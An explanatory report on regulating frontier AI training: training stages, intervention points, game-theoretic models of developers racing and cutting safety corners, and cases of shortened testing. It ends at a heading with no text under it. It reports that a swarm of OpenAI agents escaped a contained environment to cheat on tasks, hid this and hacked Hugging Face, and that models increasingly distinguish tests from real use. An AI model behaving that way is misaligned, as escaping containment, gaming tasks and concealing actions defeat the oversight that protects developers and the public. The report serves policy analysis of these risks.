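# Why governments might regulate the training of very large AI models: competition, cut corners and proposals for cooperation

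## What does it mean to regulate the training of a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Regulating its training means placing legal duties on the company while it is still building the model, before any customer has used it. This differs from regulating release (the terms on which a company may offer a finished model) and regulating use (what people and organizations, such as banks and hospitals, may do with it).

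In September 2026, the heads of three rival developers, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk, all called for AI to advance more slowly, as Connor Martin recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Their agreement did not settle whether companies in such intense competition can slow down unless a government requires them all to.

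### How a company makes a frontier model

Today's frontier models grew out of large language models, which are programs that read and write text. A frontier model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. A training run adjusts these weights until the model acquires its abilities.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the company has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Researchers track the average error, or loss. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −log p, which is zero when the model is fully confident in the correct token and large when it is confident in a wrong one. *Measuring model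 capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

A freshly pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers address this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, graders score the attempts (people, other models, or a simple check such as whether a program runs), and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 30 contributors, finds that improvements increasingly come from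 work done after pretraining. A rule that covered only pretraining would not apply to that work.

Both stages use computing power. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six operations per weight per token, so a company that runs 30 trillion tokens through a model with 500 billion weights uses about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kaplan puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators use the same unit. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way.

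Developers test a model during training, and test it more intensively near the end. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, and whether it deceives the people in charge of it. The results are often unclear. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

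AI companies usually use a model on their own projects before releasing it to the public. Much of this work is done by agents, which are models with tools and permission to act, for example by editing code or launching experiments. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August 2026, according to Yang's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, a Chinese-language report on figures the company published. Problems can start at this stage, inside the developer's own computers. Martin describes how, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, hid what they were doing, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

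Developers release models in one of two ways. Most leading developers keep the weights and let customers send requests to the company's computers, so the company can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code.

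### Who builds frontier models, and how much of the work AI does

Martin counts four companies at the top: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Sexton's list from May 2026 adds Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, dominate open-weight development.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag varies with what is measured, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer one for hacking skills. All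 such comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so open-weight models are probably further behind the real frontier.

Those unreleased models matter because companies use them to build the next ones. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". In May 2026, though, Anthropic's model Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude could also match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it was much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

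Anthropic has since published a better measure than lines of code. By August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Yang notes that Claude did not yet work with full autonomy in any category Anthropic measured.

The closest outside look at how much this speeds up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*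 (2026), and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the assessment on trust.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the estimate is roughly right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery follows the square root of labour times compute, then with no extra compute, labour must rise by the square of the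 desired speed-up, or a factor of four to nine. The model is very simple, and Cotra treats the result as very uncertain.

### Where a government could step in

A government that wanted to regulate one model from plan to product would have five natural moments to act.

| Moment | What the developer is doing | What a government could use |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Securing chips and data, planning the run | Notification: the developer tells an agency that a large run is coming. Licence: the developer may not begin without approval. |
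| During training | Pretraining, reinforcement learning, early tests | Security duties: the developer must guard the weights against theft and keep the model contained. Audit: inspectors check records and safeguards. Halt order: an agency stops the run. |
| Before internal use | Preparing to give the model access to company systems | Audit of test results and monitoring, or a required wait before the model joins research work. |
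| Before release | Final tests, safeguards against misuse | Testing by outsiders, a licence to release, or an order that blocks release. |
| After release | Serving customers, or publishing the weights | Incident reports, liability for harm, and an order to withdraw the model, which works only if the developer still controls the weights. |

These tools require very different work from the state. Notification takes little effort and doesn't stop any training, but it helps an agency know where to look. Under a licence requirement, a developer cannot start training until the agency approves. Officials must therefore judge a model that does not exist yet, which they can do only by examining the developer's plans, security and record. A halt order leaves the developer free until something goes wrong, but it is useless unless somebody with the power to issue it learns what is happening inside the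 company in time.

Under liability law, a court acts only after harm has occurred, but the prospect of paying damages can change what a company does years earlier, even without inspections. This incentive is weaker when victims cannot trace the harm to a particular model, or when the harm would cost more than the company could pay.

Existing laws fall at the milder end of this range. The European Union, California and New York mostly require documentation, risk assessments and incident reports. When Sexton surveyed the field in May 2026, the United States had no federal regulation of frontier development, and some developers worked voluntarily with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

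### What the rules would be for

Governments might regulate the training of frontier models to make each run safer, to learn what companies are building, or to control the overall pace of AI development. Much of the disagreement about such rules comes from confusing these three aims.

Security requirements, containment and testing make an individual training run safer, but a company could meet the strictest of these standards and still develop AI twice as fast next year.

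Outsiders need measurements to know what companies are building. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. By Anthropic's own measurement, about 6% of its research compute went to safety work during one week in July 2026. Outsiders can use such a figure to argue about whether 6% is enough, but it does not oblige anyone to raise it.

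Pacing AI development means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers shift computing power from research that makes models more capable to other uses, chiefly serving customers. In its illustration, such research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute. This shift would not by itself make the remaining research more secure or better supervised.

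One tool can serve more than one aim. An audited record of compute informs the public, and it could also show whether a company is keeping to a limit. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But each aim needs its own justification. Evidence that outside testing catches dangerous flaws supports a duty to test, but it does little to show whether the whole field should slow down. Likewise, a halt order against one reckless developer does not slow its competitors.

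### The central argument

The case for government oversight of training fits into four sentences.

1. Building a frontier model can endanger people outside the company that builds it, and part of that danger arises before release.
2. A developer that spends more time and money on testing, security and oversight risks losing ground to rivals that do not, so each may cut corners (do less than it would judge right if it had no rivals) even though all of them would prefer that everyone took more care.
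3. No developer can solve this through its own restraint, because it can neither bind its rivals nor check what they are doing.
4. Governments should therefore set and enforce common rules for training itself, and should agree on them across borders where the rivals sit in different countries.

Opponents reject different steps of this argument. Some doubt the danger, and others think carelessness is already punished by customers, the courts and damage to reputation. It is also possible to accept every step but the last and distrust the proposed remedy. Sexton, who wants binding federal rules, still warns that a "punitive dragnet" of oversight would drive innovation elsewhere and hand momentum to China.

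## Why would competing developers take risks that all of them would rather avoid?

A developer that reaches a powerful capability first keeps most of the gain, but if its haste causes a disaster, much of the loss falls on its rivals and on people who never dealt with any of them. Economists call harm that one party's decision imposes on others a negative externality. For example, a factory owner may dump waste into a river because a filter would cost more than the owner's own share of the damage, even though people downstream suffer the rest. A developer deciding how long to test a model faces much the same choice, but it can also be harmed by every other developer's haste.

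A company can therefore sincerely want a slower race and still not slow down. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said this would be better for the world, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why it should be so hard. The answer depends on how large the harm is compared with the prize, as an invented example shows.

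### A worked example

Two developers race for a prize worth 100. The winner collects it unless its model causes an accident, in which case each developer loses an amount L. A careful winner causes an accident 2% of the time, a hasty one 20%. If both developers are careful or both are hasty, each wins half the time, but a hasty developer beats a careful one 90% of the time.

If both are careful, each has a 49% chance of winning safely (0.5 × 0.98) and a 2% chance of losing L, so each expects 49 − 0.02L. If only one rushes, its chance of winning safely is 72% (0.9 × 0.8), but the chance of an accident rises to 18.2%, so it expects 72 − 0.182L. Its careful rival has a 9.8% chance of winning safely and faces the same accident risk. If both rush, each expects 40 − 0.2L.

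| | Accident costs each developer 100 | Accident costs each developer 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 47 each | 45 each |
| One rushes | 53.8 for the hasty one, −8.4 for the careful one | 35.6 for the hasty one, −26.6 for the careful one |
| Both rush | 20 each | 0 each |

At L = 100 this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Rushing brings a developer 53.8 instead of 47 if its rival is careful, and 20 instead of −8.4 if its rival rushes too. So both rush and get 20 each, when they could have had 47 each by being careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

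At L = 200, rushing against a careful rival yields 35.6, less than the 45 from mutual care. Each developer therefore prefers to be careful if its rival is, but neither wants to be the only careful one. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, both careful and both hasty, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other. The game takes this form once L rises above about 142, where the payoff from mutual care, 49 − 0.02L, equals the payoff from rushing against a careful rival, 72 − 0.182L.

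The two games need different policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs. An expected penalty above 6.8 would remove the gain from rushing against a careful rival, and one above 28.4 would make care the better choice even against a hasty rival. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, an expected penalty of 28.4 requires a fine of about 114, which is more than the whole prize. Governments therefore have reason to spend on detection as well as punishment.

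In the assurance game, nobody needs to be punished, but the developers need a high level of trust in each other. At L = 200, a developer does better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 74% likely to be careful. That threshold is about 95% at L = 150 and 36% at L = 400. Letting each developer inspect what the other is doing could create enough trust, and the developers might arrange this themselves.

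The developers' payoffs don't include harm to the public. Suppose an accident also causes outsiders a loss of 5,000. Their expected loss is then 100 in a careful race and 1,000 in a hasty one. An agreement between the developers to be careful would spare outsiders 900, but it would give neither company a reason to reduce the remaining 2% chance of an accident. The public can therefore have reason to want stricter rules even when the companies trust each other completely.

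*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to the starker choice of whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause. If a pause is worth nothing, success is worth W and catastrophe is worth −D, then building alone is a bad bet once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as success is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, this is an assurance game. A commenter objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to end ageing might value success far more, which would raise the threshold.

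That exchange suggests that rivals may disagree about the risk and so see different payoffs, which the tables do not show. Suppose one developer believes that L is 100 and the other believes it is 200. The first will rush whatever its rival does. The second would be careful if its rival were, but it knows the first will rush, so it rushes too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the general point that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome.

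### How far safety falls

In reality, there are more than two developers, and each chooses how many precautions to take. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of this that later papers on AI races still cite. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

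A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters relative to skimping on safety. When μ is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping, but when it is small, skimping can easily decide the race.

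The model's prediction is its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The expected gain, εse/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/n, when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

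With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls by half, the risk drops to zero with two teams and 60% with five. These results give some support to mergers and joint projects as safety measures, and to anything that makes developers less afraid of a rival winning.

Surprisingly, giving teams more information can increase the risk. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both teams know both. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take risks. Two teams that learn they are nearly equal both have reason to cut corners, whereas a team that knew it was far ahead could be safe and still win. But when skill and enmity both matter little, full public information can be safer than private information.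 If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can also reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be weak and reckless.

This is not a case against transparency in general, because each team in the model chooses its safety level once and can never react to what the others chose. Knowing a rival's capability is also different from knowing its precautions, and an inspector could report on the precautions while keeping the capabilities confidential.

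### More firms, and earlier releases

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

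Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. In the invented example, at L = 300, two developers that both rush each expect −20. A developer that drops out while its rival keeps rushing expects −60, because it still faces the 20% risk of an accident but has no chance of the prize. As Dziuda puts it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." A chief executive can therefore sincerely warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while continuing to build.

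In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the technology's arrival. When few firms are racing, it can also make the outcome safer, because each firm has more to spend on safety. Above a critical number of firms, more resources make the outcome less safe. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry. They also find that a firm can induce its rivals to slow down if it can credibly commit to caution, and that a cautious public project can improve matters in some circumstances. The model is about incentives and can't be used to determine how many firms are too many in the actual industry. Mergers also have drawbacks, such as higher prices and more concentrated power.

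A firm can also cut corners by releasing a finished product too soon. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms whose technologies may each be unsafe. Each firm can release its product at once, which reveals to everyone whether it is safe, or spend the first period on private tests that may miss a fault. A safe product earns 1 per period if it is the only one on the market. If a released product proves unsafe, the firm incurs liability costs and withdraws it. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival joins later. Because developers build on similar methods, the two technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together.

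If private tests are perfect, the firms would earn the most together by waiting whenever an untested release loses money on average. Competition can still lead them to release early, because an early release wins a larger share of the later market. In one example, liability is nine times the profit, the early firm keeps 60% of the market, both periods count equally and the two risks are moderately correlated (0.5).

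- At a 10.5% chance that a technology is unsafe, an untested release loses 0.05 on average, but the advantage of being first is worth about 0.085. Each firm releases at once whatever the other does.
- At 11% the loss is 0.10 and the advantage about 0.084, so releasing alone no longer pays. But if the rival releases too, the firms split the market and the liability, which halves the loss to 0.05, and then releasing does pay. Both waiting and both rushing are stable. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race driven by fear of missing out.
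- At 12% the loss is 0.20. Even half of it outweighs the advantage, and both firms wait.

Competition can also cause delay. If private tests are weak and the two technologies are very similar, each firm can learn about its own product by watching its rival's release, so each would like the other to go first. Fewer firms then release early than would be best for the two together. In the model, as the probability of danger rises, firms go from releasing too early to holding back too much. At still higher probabilities the distortion disappears, because neither firm wants to release an untested product.

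This qualifies the claim that competition always produces haste. It is less reassuring about training than about release, however, because a firm can learn from a rival's released product, while much of what goes wrong during training stays inside the company. The calculation also assumes that a firm can limit the damage by withdrawing a faulty product, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

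### Long races and watchful rivals

All these models have one or two rounds. In a longer race, developers can watch and respond to one another, which changes the prospects for cooperation.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. Players earn some income at each step, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Some players always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe players advance faster, for example 1.5 times as fast, but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

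In a short race, the prize dominates the payoffs. If everybody is unsafe, the prize arrives 1.5 times as fast but survives only with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance of a setback. Universal safety is therefore better when p exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between these thresholds, safe behaviour does not spread even though everybody would be better off if all were safe. The 3 is the ratio of what unsafe and safe players win against one opponent of each type, setting aside speed and setbacks. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5 prizes, while a safe player wins half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5.

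When the risk from unsafe behaviour is between 33% and 78%, everybody would be better off if all players acted safely, yet the population drifts towards unsafe behaviour. Han and colleagues would regulate in this range. Above 78%, players are careful anyway, and below 33%, a safety rule would do more harm than good. In a long race, the income from each step matters more than the prize at the end, and strategies that begin safely do well. Players can then even be more cautious than the risk warrants.

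The thresholds shouldn't guide policy, because a 33% chance of a disaster for everyone is unacceptable even if the same chance of losing a company's earnings may be acceptable. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when the racers share the setback, but this still leaves out the harm to people who aren't racing.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, explains more precisely why it matters whether firms can observe each other. In its model, two firms keep advancing until they stop for good, and the danger comes from building more powerful technology, not from using what already exists. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk of disaster outweighs the extra profit from moving ahead of a rival that stands still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms find out slowly enough, each can have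 reason to keep racing forever as long as the other does, and disaster is then certain.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. When each firm thinks it quite likely that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible equilibria. Better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops is tempted to wait for that before stopping itself. This temptation disappears only when detection is fast enough.

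*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, allows firms to slow down and speed up again. In its model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which firms can develop AI. There is no risk while the leading firm stays level with safety knowledge. Once it moves ahead, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

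By racing together instead of keeping to the pace of safety, the firms raise their profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival doesn't slow. What happens depends on where the risk of racing, expressed as a rate of disaster, falls between these two values:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they are better off racing than pacing together.
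- Between the two values, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms would rather pace, but neither wants to do it alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because even a lone firm gains by slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh show that, under fairly general conditions, firms that can see each other's progress immediately can keep a common pace whenever both prefer it to racing, because each knows that speeding up would start a race. These firms do not face a prisoner's dilemma, but the dilemma returns when companies hide their best models. At moderate levels of risk, firms can then keep a common pace only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. If the delay is long, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices, and the rival responds too late to take the lead away.

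Developers do use unreleased models to build the next ones, so this delay exists in practice. The result supports outside scrutiny of what companies are building, but it doesn't show that firms left to themselves will move at the speed the public would choose. Firms count only their own lost profits, so when the risk is below the lower value, they are content to race no matter how many outsiders would be harmed.

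*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict. In the experiment, 338 participants played a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The data did not support either of two predictions the researchers had made in advance: that players would be safer at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

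Players reacted to each other instead. The odds that a player would choose unsafely were nearly twice as high after an opponent had done so, and players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the findings need to be tested again. The participants were also playing for themselves in a short game, with no company board, engineers or regulators involved. Still, the result fits the assurance game better than the idea that a developer will rush whatever others do.

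### Does safety really cost speed?

Every model above assumes that care slows a developer down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* states that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. Some kinds of safety work clearly do slow development. Waiting for test results can delay a company by three weeks, and a chip running a safety experiment can't also run an experiment on capabilities.

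Other safety work makes the product better. The reinforcement learning that makes a model decline harmful requests also teaches it to follow instructions, and customers won't hand important work to an agent that lies about what it has done. Good security protects the weights, which are the company's most valuable asset because a rival that steals them catches up immediately. Developers have their own reasons to do this work, so the models of competition apply best to precautions that no customer will notice, such as a longer search for rare dangerous behaviour or a delay before a new model starts work inside the company.

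The pressure to cut corners depends heavily on how much speed a developer gains by doing so. In the invented example at L = 100, haste beats care 90% of the time. If that figure fell below about 79%, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. Below about 66%, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Policies that make safety work quicker, such as shared tests or better tools, can therefore reduce the pressure without any penalty. Someone who thinks precautions delay a developer by a few days in a year-long race has good reason to doubt that competition forces anyone to skip them.

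### Does the winner take everything?

In these models, the dilemma also requires a much larger prize for the winner than for the loser. If the winner in the example gets 70 and the loser 30, a developer that rushes against a careful rival at L = 100 can expect about 35, well below the 47 it could expect if both were careful. Sharing the prize even this modestly removes the dilemma, although two developers who distrust each other could still end up rushing.

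So far, the market looks more like one that several developers can share. Several companies sell frontier models, and open-weight models trail them by only months. A lead of that length earns money but doesn't end the competition. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that deciding to race makes opponents more likely to race too. They think racing isn't in a developer's own interest, given the dangers and the alternatives.

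Choi and colleagues list several reasons why the advantage of being first could grow. Users supply data that improve a product and attract more users. An assistant that has learned a customer's habits is hard to replace. As frontier models become more expensive, the market can support fewer companies building them. Most importantly, a company with a better internal model may build the next one faster, so that a small lead widens. Choi and colleagues also note research suggesting that the advantage from user data is weaker when rivals can get the same data or when extra data soon stop helping.

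The feedback from better models to faster research is the most important of these for the argument about training. If it stays weak, AI development resembles the long race described by Han and colleagues, in which developers have steady income and repeated chances to respond. If recursive self-improvement makes it strong, development becomes more like the short race for one enormous prize. Developers' beliefs matter as much as the truth, because a company that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will cut the same corners as one that is right.

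### When do customers, reputation and courts reward care?

Competition makes many products safer. Airlines maintain their planes partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Buyers of AI likewise punish faults that hurt them, such as invented facts or leaked data, and a business that plans to sell to the same customers for years has a reputation to protect.

Market pressure works less well against the dangers that motivate rules on training. A bank buying an AI model gains nothing extra if the developer has made it harder for a stranger to design a weapon with the same model. Buyers can't easily see how well a company guards its weights or supervises the AI agents it uses internally. Reputation encourages caution only when customers survive an accident and make repeat purchases, and the worst accidents would be rare and might happen without a smaller one first. A catastrophe would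 also harm careful developers along with the careless one, so a firm's own caution doesn't protect it from its rivals' mistakes.

Liability can make a developer take harm to others into account. In the example with L = 100, if whoever causes an accident must pay a further 40, rushing against a careful rival is no longer profitable. If the further payment is about 290, care becomes the better choice even against a hasty rival. But that is nearly three times the value of the prize, and may be more than the company could pay.

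A developer captures only part of the benefit of its product, so making it pay for all of the harm can make it too cautious from society's point of view. Choi and colleagues calculate that a single firm's liability should equal the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is consumers' benefit per unit of the firm's profit. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm does, the firm should pay for a third of the harm. With two competing firms, the same formula aligns their joint interest with society's, but each may still release early to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct regulation when governments can't do much to reduce the advantage of being first.

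### What makes cooperation likelier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats safety as a collective action problem and names five conditions that help companies cooperate. Each condition corresponds to a number in the worked example.

| Condition | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer thinks it likely that its rival will be careful |
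| Shared upside | Mutual care pays well (the 47 or 45) |
| Low exposure | A careful developer loses little if its rival rushes (the −8.4 or −26.6) |
| Low advantage | Rushing against a careful rival gains little (the 53.8 or 35.6) |
| Shared downside | Both developers do badly if both rush (the 20 or 0) |

Strengthening one condition can make up for weakness in another, which is useful because fierce competitors rarely trust each other. At L = 200, a developer needed to be 74% confident that its rival would be careful before being careful itself became the better choice. If some arrangement cut a careful developer's loss against a hasty rival from 26.6 to 10, the required confidence would fall to about 52%. Early warning could do this, because a developer that learns within days that its rival has started to rush can respond before the gap becomes large.

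## Have AI companies cut corners on safety because of competition?

The race models explain how competition could make developers careless, but only particular decisions can show that it has. A decision counts as evidence if the company shortened or skipped a safety step it had considered necessary, and did so because of a rival rather than a mistake, a shortage of staff or a wish to start earning money sooner. The company must have considered the step necessary because dropping a useless test does not make a model less safe.

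Outsiders can often see that a safety step is missing. It is harder to establish what the company thought of the step, although its policies, past practice and staff advice offer some evidence. Its motive is the hardest to establish, since executives seldom write down that they dropped a test because of a competitor. The known cases come mostly from leaks and companies' own disclosures, so they are not a representative sample of developers' behavior.

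| Case | Did the company shorten or skip a safety step? | Had it considered the step necessary? | Was a rival the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing of o3, 2025 | Yes, from months to days for some testers | Partly: it had allowed six months for an earlier model | Probably in part; a tester blamed demand |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | It published the safety document weeks late | Probably: it did publish one | No direct evidence |
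| xAI's Grok 3, 2025 | It released the model without a safety document | Unclear | No direct evidence |
| Security warnings at OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, it added no safeguards after staff raised the alarm | Two employees thought more was needed; executives went ahead | Executives cited the release date, not a rival |
| The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Staff let a suspicious test continue, and restarted tests soon after a break-in | Unclear | No direct evidence |

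### Shorter tests and missing documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the work also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023. Some had less than a week with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

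METR, which evaluated o3 for OpenAI, had three weeks to test an earlier version of the model. It warned at the time that more thorough testing would probably reveal further capabilities or risks, as Swan notes in *Safety Versus Profits*. OpenAI replied that the early versions were "basically identical" to the finished ones.

OpenAI clearly shortened the tests, but it is less clear that the company thought the extra time was necessary. It had tested one earlier model for six months but had not promised to do the same for later ones, and automated tests can do in days what once took people weeks. OpenAI had, however, promised to train special versions of its models to see how far someone could push them towards misuse, such as developing a biological weapon, so it presumably thought that test was worth running. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, feared it was not fully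 doing this for its most advanced models.

One person testing o3 said of OpenAI that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Demand is different from competition, but the two are connected, because a company without competitors would lose little by keeping eager customers waiting. When Obsolete, an online publication, asked about the Financial Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety framework. According to Swan, the framework lets OpenAI consider a rival's release of a similarly dangerous model when deciding whether to release its own, so the company had at least foreseen that competition might change what it was willing to release.

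The missing documents are weaker evidence. Developers usually release a new model with a safety document, often called a model card or system card, that describes how they tested the model and what they found. Google published the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people started using the model. xAI still had not published one for Grok 3 when Swan wrote about it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier.

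Google may have finished testing on time and been slow to write up the results, so a late document does not prove that the tests were late. But nobody outside the company could check this while the model was already in use. Publication was voluntary, so a company could skip it without breaking any law. Swan blames competitive pressure for the whole pattern but offers no evidence about what Google's or xAI's managers were thinking.

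### Warnings inside OpenAI

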